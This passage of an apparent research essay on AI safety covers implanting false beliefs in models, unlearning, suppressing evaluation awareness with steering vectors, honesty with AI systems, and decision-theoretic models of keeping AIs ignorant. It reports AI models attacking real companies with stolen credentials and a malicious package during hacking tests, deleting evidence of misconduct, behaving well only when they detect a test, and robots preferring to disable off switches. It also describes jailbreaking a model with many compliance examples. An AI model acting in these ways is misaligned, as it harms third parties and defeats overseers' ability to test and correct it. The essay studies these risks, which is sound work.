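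So far, SDF has worked about as well or better on more capable models, even though they might be better at recognizing falsehoods. Wang and colleagues found that belief in the blatant falsehoods stayed about the same across three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues found that belief stayed level or grew as models went from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models learn more from the same documents. The belief also survived further training on mathematical reasoning, an unrelated subject.

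These results count against a strong version of the brittleness objection, but the models were far weaker than today's best, and the tests isolated them from the world. A model that works for hours with a search engine will keep finding recipes that list 350°F. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may gradually correct a false belief, and they didn't test this thoroughly. Slocum and colleagues note that many safety uses would require a large system of connected false beliefs, and they implanted only isolated ones.

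### When the falsehood spreads to other subjects

One of the implanted falsehoods was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done well in trials and won unanimous approval. Its approval was actually controversial, and the drug was later withdrawn. When asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model trained with a basic version of SDF cited Relyvrio and its supposed results. Relyvrio could even come up in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

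Slocum and colleagues attribute this to training on a narrow set of documents. If thousands of texts in a row mention Relyvrio, the model learns to predict it everywhere. The effect was also visible in the model's internal activity. On ordinary web pages unrelated to the implanted subject, the average difference between the activity before and after SDF still contained information about that subject.

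The researchers greatly reduced the stray mentions, with little loss of belief, by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a special marker. The model didn't have to predict the marker, but could learn to bring up the subject only after seeing it. The models still brought up the subject somewhat more often than before the training. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs also often revealed the falsehood. The researchers blame this on the invented documents' expressions of surprise, which developers could remove.

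General ability declined less. Wang and colleagues found little change in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B on standard tests. GPT-4o mini got much worse, but they think this was because OpenAI's training service required them to present each document as a chatbot's reply.

### Teaching false biology

Implanting false beliefs in a model might stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four dangerous subjects, including the poison ricin. They then got around the model's refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance. The model almost always gave the false information, such as a petrol bomb recipe that used orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

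The model's score on a college chemistry test didn't fall, so the false chemistry apparently hadn't spread much. Its score on a test of resistance to harmful requests dropped from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues left several questions open, including whether a user could discover the truth by comparing many answers and whether a model that can search the web would find it.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a much less successful attempt to do this for a whole field. The researchers had already filtered dangerous biology out of their models' training data and hoped that adding false biology would protect the models further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 documents on the subject in two ways. The "weak" version contained errors that only an expert was meant to notice. The "strong" version changed the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed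 the rewritten documents into the last stage of training.

On multiple-choice questions, the false documents seemed to make the filtered models slightly slower to relearn the missing biology. Otherwise the documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. To the researchers' surprise, they often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology.

They suggest two explanations. One is that the false documents still sounded like biology. A model that has read a lot of such text may get better at guessing which answer a biologist would have written, even if every fact in the text was wrong. This is plausible because a model can answer many of the test's original questions from the options alone.

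The other is that Claude rewrote each document separately, with no shared description of a false world. One document might claim that a protein helps a virus enter cells while another claims that the same protein keeps it out, so the errors don't form a consistent belief. Experiments with SDF support this explanation. Slocum and colleagues found that agreement between the documents and the description of the false world mattered much more than realism. Wang and colleagues found that a bug had kept their model from seeing that description when it wrote its first drafts, some of which contradicted it. Revising those drafts greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs, but revision helped only modestly once the researchers had fixed the bug.

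If this is right, false biology could still work, but developers would have to invent a consistent alternative to a large part of the subject, which takes far more invention than a false recipe. They would also have to keep the alternative from contradicting the ordinary biology they want the model to know.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested a related method against harmful requests in general, training small models on answers that tried to comply but were incompetent. This didn't make the models harder to misuse either, but circuit breaking did.

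### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge without putting a falsehood in its place. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains a model on two collections of text. For text on the subject to be forgotten, it pushes the model's internal activity h′ away from its original activity h until the two are unrelated, which means that

(h · h′) / (|h| |h′|) ≈ 0

For harmless text, it keeps h′ as close to h as possible. A variant also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to suppress it even under such disturbances.

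The second collection protects only the knowledge it covers, so the developers have to decide where the forbidden subject ends. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez et al., 2025) stresses that in fields such as biology and computer security, the same knowledge can be both useful and dangerous, and that a model may combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose. So developers face the same choice as in the Harry Potter experiments, between removing too little and ruining nearby knowledge, which here includes legitimate science.

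Some methods damage a model's abilities well beyond the targeted subject. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers decided against using TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Circuit breaking did less harm to general ability, but it made models worse at using biology abstracts. That helps against someone trying to poison people, but it would also hinder a doctor who wanted help with a research paper.

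Further training can often restore knowledge that unlearning has removed. *Deep Ignorance* explains this by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training rarely changes a finished model's underlying abilities. The model usually learns a thin "wrapper" around them, which makes them seem to have changed. Rathi and Radford likewise argue that models aren't organised so that engineers can cut out one ability cleanly.

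The same doubt applies to implanted beliefs, since the truth may remain in the model. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an implanted belief passes only if the model can't tell it from its genuine beliefs even after being trained to do so. Probes detected most of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted, which suggests that few implanted beliefs would pass.

A developer can get around the wrapper by making a model forget and then training a new model from scratch to imitate it. The new model learns the remaining abilities without ever having had the missing knowledge. According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed that the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. However, their models had at most 500 million parameters, and the method gives up the main advantage of unlearning, that it works on a model the developer already has.

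## What happens when a model is kept from noticing that it is being tested?

Filtering, editing and unlearning change what a model knows. Engineers can also interfere with a single thought while the model runs, without changing its knowledge. So far they have mostly done this to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, much as a driver slows down for a speed camera. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. The problem probably gets worse with scale. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in 15 models with 0.27 to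 70 billion parameters and found that it followed a regular trend with size (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

To tell whether a model thinks it is in a test, researchers look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. They can't just ask the model, because the question suggests a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. The model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

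### How to suppress a thought

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses 16 pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Researchers then take the difference between the model's average internal activity h on the two kinds of prompt at a given layer, much as they do to build a truth probe:

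v = mean(h | test) − mean(h | real use)

The result, v, is called a steering vector. During an evaluation, the researchers subtract a multiple of it from the model's activity:

h′ = h − αv

The model continues its computation from h′. If the method works, the model behaves as though it hadn't noticed the signs of a test, although they are still in the prompt.

The steering strength α is hard to choose because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the model write nonsense. *Disentangling* steered only some of the model's 64 layers because steering all of them at once produced incoherent text.

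Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many patterns called features. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. One feature in Sonnet 4.5 responded to "fake or suspicious content", and training had made it more active in tests that tempt the model to misbehave.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. They repeated the scenarios while suppressing various vectors and features related to tests, then tried two other sets of scenarios.

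| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Bad actions normally | Bad actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength in the first set of scenarios. The model mentioned a test somewhat less often but never misbehaved. This suggests that its misbehavior in the main experiment wasn't just the result of disturbing it.

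Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the previous model, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the research scenarios. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training. With some vectors suppressed, that version misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 in the first set. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, but not all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, reaches a similar view because the model also improved in situations it couldn't have told apart from real use.

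In longer conversations, suppression mainly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and the model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, it managed a mine that was polluting a river. It normally said this looked like a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept prioritizing production after 47 people arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning.

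### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, using some pairs of prompts from *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (Hua et al., 2025). The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Of the four test-related vectors, only one clearly made the model behave worse when suppressed. It came from contrasting a simulated conversation, meant as a test, with an ordinary one. Suppressing it made the model more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The model misbehaved more than an unmodified Opus 4.5 but less than an unmodified Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

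Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone, framed anyone for a crime or sabotaged research in these tests, with or without suppression. Suppression didn't change its scores on practical biology questions either, so the researchers found no evidence that it had been hiding what it knew. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises similar results for Claude Mythos Preview, which also became more cooperative with misuse but hardly more deceptive. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far only modestly affected its behaviour.

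Suppression was also incomplete. Anthropic looked for awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express, using an "activation oracle", a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Suppression nearly eliminated mentions of a test in the blackmail scenario, but the oracle still often found signs that the model recognised one. This measure may overstate awareness, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64% of responses in which the model was unaware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

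OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different way to check whether evaluation awareness accounts for good behaviour. The researchers took 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each redid the last step of these tasks with simulated tools. Sol's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 2.8% of cases and Astra's in 9.6%. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53%. When the researchers left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, the drop was about 57%.

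So the awareness that Astra put into words doesn't explain its better behaviour, though unstated awareness still might. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model has noticed. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provided little evidence about the model's real tendencies.

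### Real tendencies or damage?

If a model behaves worse when its awareness of being tested is suppressed, it may have behaved better before because it recognised the test. But the intervention may also have damaged its judgement, so that it now behaves badly by mistake.

Anthropic's controls suggest that suppression didn't damage the model, and so do its pairs of prompts, which don't mention good or bad behaviour. But Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud about whether to do so. Models that misbehave in these scenarios without any intervention usually do reason about it. Anthropic suggests that suppression may have made Sonnet 4.5 take every available action without thinking about ethics, or may simply have made its reasoning worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also warns that strong steering can reduce a model's general performance, which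 makes the results harder to interpret.

The controls may also be less reliable than they seem. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's method on the open-weight model GLM-5. According to the news site gentic.news, vectors from unrelated sentences affected the model's behaviour in a blackmail scenario as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. If so, a difference between a steered and an unsteered model is, by itself, weak evidence that the change in evaluation awareness caused it. Finding that a few control vectors are harmless on one model also doesn't show that the method is safe on another.

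A steering vector can also affect more than the concept it is named for. In the *Disentangling* experiments, steering cut refusals of harmful tasks by about a quarter, from 31% to 23.1%, and mentions of a test by about a fifth, from 14% to 11%. A method that acted on individual neurons removed far more of the mentions at a similar refusal rate, so the steering vector probably reduced refusals partly by some means other than suppressing awareness of the test. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a vector for a small Llama model that distinguished prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use about 81% of the time, but notes that a vector that detects tests isn't necessarily what makes a model underperform in them.

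Even a precise intervention might remove too much, because the thought "this is a test" is closely connected to other useful thoughts. An implausible story or a conveniently unguarded file may be a sign of either a test or fraud. Anthropic acknowledges that wondering about tests may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. If it is, the model would have the same suspicion in real use, and suppressing it during a test would show the behaviour of a more gullible model than Opus 4.6.

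Models do not always behave better when they notice a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering several open-weight models towards and away from test awareness. This changed how readily they complied with harmful requests and stereotypes, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

I read the results for Sonnet 4.5 as a warning about its test scores, not as an estimate of how often it misbehaves in use.

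### Changing the test instead

Developers can avoid some of these problems by removing the signs of a test instead of the model's ability to notice them. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models couldn't reliably distinguish real use from ordinary tasks run in its improved test environment. When prompted, they could still distinguish AISI's tests of harmful behaviour from harmless real use, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is. Removing "metacognitive" instructions, which tell a model to think about its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models.

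A simpler option is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to produce a certain marker whenever it recognised a test. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and worked better than steering vectors. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model. But the more effective statement was false, and it works only as long as the model believes it.

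### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can hurt people if it mistakes real use for a test, while the reverse mistake may waste the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

Each model had to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag", by breaking into another machine. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. When the models came across real systems, they assumed these were part of the exercise.

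Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and got into a database of company records. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

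Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and put it on PyPI, a public software registry. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for its connections and the computers' date was in 2026. The authorities and the date were genuine, so Mythos 5 had mistaken gaps in its knowledge for flaws in a simulation. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company that the model didn't know existed, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

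The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 didn't need to be certain about its situation to act safely. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, gains 1 point for finding the flag, and loses 1,000 for attacking a real company. The attack has an expected score of 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9, so the model should leave the target alone. Anthropic says that going to such lengths was not ideal behaviour, whatever Mythos 5 believed.

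Nobody ran the same exercises without the false statement about internet access, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the incidents. Anthropic thinks a different prompt might have changed what the models did, and that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept them off the internet. It doesn't describe any attempt to suppress evaluation awareness, so the case is not evidence about whether a model that believed every exercise was real would have been more careful. The research model's better behaviour may not reflect a general improvement, because each model faced a different exercise.

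AISI's tests of Astra give some support to the idea of a clear list. In a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality.

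Suspecting a test can make a model either more or less careful. Anthropic, quoted in Futurism, argued that if a real situation seems outlandish, it is safer for Sonnet 4.5 to question it than to "play along with potentially harmful actions". A model that suspected a test had a reason to refuse in the scenarios with a temptation, but a reason to continue in the hacking exercise, where breaking in was the task.

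### Why should a model believe its developers?

Lying to models in tests, like training false beliefs into them, may make them doubt true statements. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) argues that this could matter a great deal if models develop goals their developers didn't choose. A company might then want to offer a model something in return for its cooperation, but the model could reasonably suspect that the offer was another test, because people routinely lie to models in tests and control most of what they see.

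If a company makes 10 genuine offers and 990 fake ones in the same words, a model that can't tell them apart should give every offer, including the genuine ones, a 1% chance of being genuine.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, proposes an "honesty string", a piece of text that a company would use only when telling the truth. If the company included the string in 10 genuine offers and, by mistake, in one fake offer, a model that saw the string could be about 91% sure (10 out of 11) that the offer was genuine.

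Forethought's draft turns this into detailed rules for an imaginary AI company. Only designated staff could use the honesty tags, software would remove them from everyone else's messages, and an officer would check every use and publish quarterly reports. The company would train its models to recognise the tags. It could still use steering vectors or other methods to make a model unaware of the policy, but would promise not to make false offers of cooperation to a model in that state. It would also keep records of tests involving deception so that it could later compensate any model that was harmed, if that idea turns out to apply to AI.

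Strict honesty with models would make many tests impossible. Developers invent rare or dangerous situations to learn how a model behaves in them, and a model that always knew which situations were invented could behave differently in real ones. *Being honest with AIs* argues that some deception in tests is acceptable and needn't ruin a company's credibility, because simple rules can allow deception in tests and forbid it in negotiations. The essay suggests telling some copies of the model about the deception and giving them a chance to object.

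Such rules help only if a model can work out what they are and when they apply, as the same essay acknowledges. A test might include a convincing but invented honesty policy, and a model that knew about such tests could wonder whether the real policy was invented too. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake, and that a model could find it in its training data or online. But a company can also mislead a model by mistake. Anthropic wrongly believed that three models had no internet access and told them so in its prompt. A future model that reads about these incidents will have good reason to check what it is told.

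## When is an ignorant AI safer than an informed one?

An AI that checks what people tell it will usually achieve more of its goals. This is good for its overseers if they share those goals, but may be bad for them if they don't.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence. One gambler may know only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, while another knows far more about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, both estimates are correct relative to their evidence, so it isn't clear why anyone should rely on the second when betting. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, which proved that an agent always expects to do at least as well if it looks at free evidence before choosing.

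Suppose an agent can pick one of several acts A, either now or after a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. EU(A | Eₖ) is the score it expects from act A after seeing result Eₖ. Good's theorem states that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max EU(A | Eₖ) ≥ max EU(A)

where "max" means the score of the best available act. The left side is the expected score of looking first and then choosing. The right side is the expected score of choosing now.

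To prove this, let A* be the best act without the observation. After any result Eₖ, the agent can still choose A*, so the best act then is at least as good as A*. The left side is therefore at least Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(A* | Eₖ). This sum averages the expected utility of A* over the possible results, so it equals EU(A*), the right side.

The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the agent sees. Otherwise looking is strictly better, as it was for the traveller who rang the bus company. Others reached similar results before Good, including Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Frank Ramsey in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note still unpublished when he died in 1930.

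The theorem has exceptions even for a single agent. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who could look up the villain of a crime novel for free, which would spoil the book. In another example, a psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she predicts you will choose if you have no evidence. Somebody who saw her do it offers you a note naming the box, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you trust her prediction, you expect to get $1 without the note but only 90 cents after reading it. The note hurts you because the psychologist has already acted on a prediction of what you would do without it.

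### When the overseer wants something else

Good's theorem measures the value of information by the goals of the agent that receives it. Suppose an AI chooses acts by its own score U, and its operator cares about a different score V. After learning something, the AI chooses an act that it expects to do at least as well on U as the act it would have chosen otherwise. That act may do much worse on V, so the theorem doesn't protect the operator. If the AI wants to manipulate her, the theorem implies that it expects to gain from learning what would sway her.

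In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse a case where keeping an AI ignorant helps its overseer. She wants to give a task to an AI whose goals may differ from hers, and she can neither limit its options nor punish it. She can test it on the task first and keep it from knowing whether it is in a test or in real use. If she commits to a testing plan in advance, she can catch a misaligned AI during the tests or make it behave well in real use. With enough tests, she can do either as well as she likes. If she can't commit to a plan, testing helps only if the AI has trouble telling tests from real use.

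As an invented example, suppose a misaligned AI gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving in real use, 2 for doing the real task honestly, and 0 for misbehaving in a test, because the overseer then never uses it. An AI that recognises tests behaves well in all of them, misbehaves afterwards and gets 10. An AI that can't tell tests from real use has to follow the same policy in both. If there is only one test, it does best by misbehaving at random some of the time, but if there are four or more, it does best by never misbehaving.

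This AI knows that tests exist and only lacks the ability to tell which situations are tests. Removing a whole subject from an AI's knowledge, such as human psychology, would probably have worse side effects.

### A worked trade-off

The following example, also with invented numbers, includes both the benefit and the drawback of keeping an AI ignorant. An AI could learn what would sway its operator. An aligned AI would use this knowledge to explain things to her better, while a misaligned one would use it to manipulate her. The table shows how much value the operator gets.

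| | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Informed | 8 | −20 |

Let p be the probability that the AI is misaligned. An informed AI gives the operator 8(1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 28p on average, and an ignorant one always gives her 5. Ignorance is better if 5 > 8 − 28p, so if p is greater than 3/28, or about 11%.

This assumes that the exclusion works perfectly and has no side effects. Suppose instead that it fails with probability q, leaving the AI informed after all, and that it always costs k in side effects. These include harm to things the AI can't see, which stays small only if such things are hard to damage by accident. The operator's expected gain from the exclusion is then

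(1 − q)(28p − 3) − k

so the exclusion pays only if (1 − q)(28p − 3) is greater than k. For example, if p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the gain before side effects is 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3. A side-effect cost of 1 still leaves the operator slightly better off, but a cost of 2 makes the exclusion a mistake.

An unreliable exclusion can therefore be worth having if it has few side effects, but even a reliable one can be a bad idea if the AI is probably aligned. At p = 0.05, a perfect exclusion with no side effects loses 1.6, because it mostly deprives the operator of good explanations.

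The formula also assumes that the exclusion is equally likely to fail for both kinds of AI. A misaligned AI has more reason to find out what would sway the operator, so it may be more likely to get around the exclusion. If it does so 90% of the time and an aligned AI never tries, then at p = 0.2 the exclusion fails in only 18% of all cases. But it leaves the operator 25 points better off in just 2% of cases and 3 points worse off in 80%, an average loss of 1.9 points before side effects. A developer who tested the exclusion mainly on aligned AIs would greatly overestimate its value.

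The result depends heavily on how much the AI could achieve with full knowledge. If an informed, aligned AI gave the operator 30 instead of 8, ignorance would be better only if p exceeded 50%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. If an agent faces the same problems as the person it works for, she can safely leave every decision to it only if its values are nearly identical to hers. But if the agent can also take on problems that are beyond her, a capable and somewhat misaligned agent may serve her better than a perfectly aligned one that can take on fewer problems.

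Nobody can measure p, q and k for an advanced AI beforehand, but the formula still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who thinks exclusions are brittle expects q to be close to 1, and someone who worries about ignorant AIs expects k to be large. Either belief is enough to reject an exclusion, even for someone who thinks the AI is quite likely misaligned.

### When a safeguard makes people careless

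The formula leaves out how people react to the exclusion. If they believe an AI can't manipulate anyone, they may stop reviewing its advice or give it more power. A misaligned AI that gets around the exclusion can then do more harm than it could have done without the exclusion.

Suppose that without these precautions a successful manipulation lowers the operator's score by 60 points instead of 20. With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and no side effects, her expected scores are as follows.

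| Situation | Operator's expected score |
|---|---|
| No exclusion, precautions kept | 2.4 |
| Exclusion, precautions kept | 3.7 |
| Exclusion, precautions relaxed | −0.3 |

With the exclusion, she is 1.3 points better off if she stays careful but 2.7 points worse off if she relaxes her precautions. In this example, the exclusion leaves her worse off if relaxing the precautions raises the loss from a manipulation above 33.

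Relaxing precautions is sometimes reasonable, since reviews take time and money. But people should base the decision on how often the exclusion fails, and failures are hard to notice because an AI that has learned to manipulate its reviewers without their knowledge looks the same to them as one that never learned to.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano's two objections to the behaviorist genie can be restated as doubts about the numbers in this trade-off. The first is that hardly anyone would accept such a large loss of ability. He adds in his comment on Arbital that all the reasonable ways of controlling AI would have to fail first, and that he would leave the idea alone until researchers had run out of urgent things to think about.

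Competition makes this objection stronger than the table suggests. A company whose AI yields 5 may lose its customers to a rival whose AI usually yields 8, even if p is so high that everyone would be safer with ignorant AIs. The gap would probably be much wider than 3 points for a genie that can't infer the unspoken conditions of a command.

The objection is weaker against narrower exclusions. Removing dangerous biology from the training data did little harm to the general ability of small language models, and most leading developers already filter some data for safety. They accept the loss because it is small and few customers want the missing knowledge.

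Christiano's second objection is that an AI that becomes dangerous once it thinks about people has a deeper fault, which would also cause trouble elsewhere. If he is right, the table's value for the ignorant, misaligned AI is too high. Suppose this AI finds other ways to do harm and gives the operator −10 instead of 5. The exclusion is then worth 13p − 3 before counting failures and side effects, so it helps only if p exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. If the misaligned AI does as much harm when it is ignorant as when it is informed, the exclusion never helps.

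An exclusion can reduce the risk even if it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A developer who isn't sure whether an AI has a deep fault can withhold the knowledge that would make it most harmful while looking for one. With the less favourable numbers and p = 0.3, the exclusion still gains 0.9. Christiano's point about a deeper fault is a good reason not to rely on an exclusion alone, but it rules out using one only if manipulation adds little to the harm the AI would do anyway.

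An exclusion can also make an AI's harmful goals harder to find. If an informed AI manipulates somebody during a test, its developers learn there is a problem. An ignorant AI with the same goals may pass the test, and its developers may discover those goals only after the exclusion has failed.

### Does uncertainty make an AI ask first?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents a model in which a robot is safer because it is unsure what a person wants. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide.

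*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the model with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

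Rob has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident that the booking is good. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, asking first is worth 40.5 on average, only slightly more than the 40 from booking at once. Other sources of information can also remove the reason to ask. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noticed that a robot that can find out what people want in some other way may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide. A designer might conclude that an AI should know nothing about people except what they tell it.

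Neth gives several reasons to doubt that such an AI would always ask. Alice may lie, deceive herself or be misheard. In the second version of the example, Rob does better by booking without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. Good's theorem still holds, so hearing her answer would never lower Rob's expected score if Rob could then ignore it. But asking for permission means doing what she says, which can lower that score.

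One response would be to keep Rob from considering that people ever give misleading answers, but Neth thinks this is not promising. An AI that trusted everyone would do badly at many real tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and people would be unlikely to use it for anything critical. Earlier work also found that an AI with a mistaken model of people may fail to defer to them.

An AI may also not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real AIs may meet neither condition, since perfect revision takes too much computing power and a well-informed AI would know that its updating can go wrong. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case also sometimes refuse free information, because it might mislead them. An AI like this might leave a gap in its knowledge alone, but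 it would also have less reason to ask people what they want.

### How ignorance can make an AI ask less

Alice knows everything relevant to the hotel booking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the AI and the person each see only part of the situation. Both want to maximise the same score.

In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing scores 0.

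| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, for an average score of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user knows that every question is about new code, and she says yes only if she has the new system. The average score rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an AI can have a good reason to act without asking a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

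An AI can always leave the decision to a person who has all the information it has, and it never needs to ask her if it has all the information she has. Making an AI less informed does not always make it ask more often, as a counterexample from Garber and colleagues shows.

In this example, an AI can offer to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, though it sometimes introduces new ones. It doesn't know whether she is a novice or an expert, and she doesn't know how many bugs there are. All six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

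| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can distinguish all three levels does best to fix the code at once if there are many bugs, because this helps both novices and experts. Otherwise, it does best to ask first. Novices say yes and experts say no, so the AI fixes the code exactly when this helps, and its average score is 11/6, or about 1.83.

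Now suppose the AI's designers keep it from distinguishing "some" bugs from "many". Its best policy is then to ask when there are few bugs and otherwise fix the code at once. It therefore asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average score falls to 5/3 (about 1.67). Experts whose code has "some" bugs now get repairs they would have refused.

This AI could ask every time, but an expert wouldn't know whether it was asking about few bugs or many. On average, the repairs would do her more harm than good, so she would always say no and miss the ones that would help her. The average score would fall to 1.5.

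Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a version of the file example with three operating systems, the AI asks about both kinds of code if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, it asks about only one kind, and the average score rises from 1 to 4/3.

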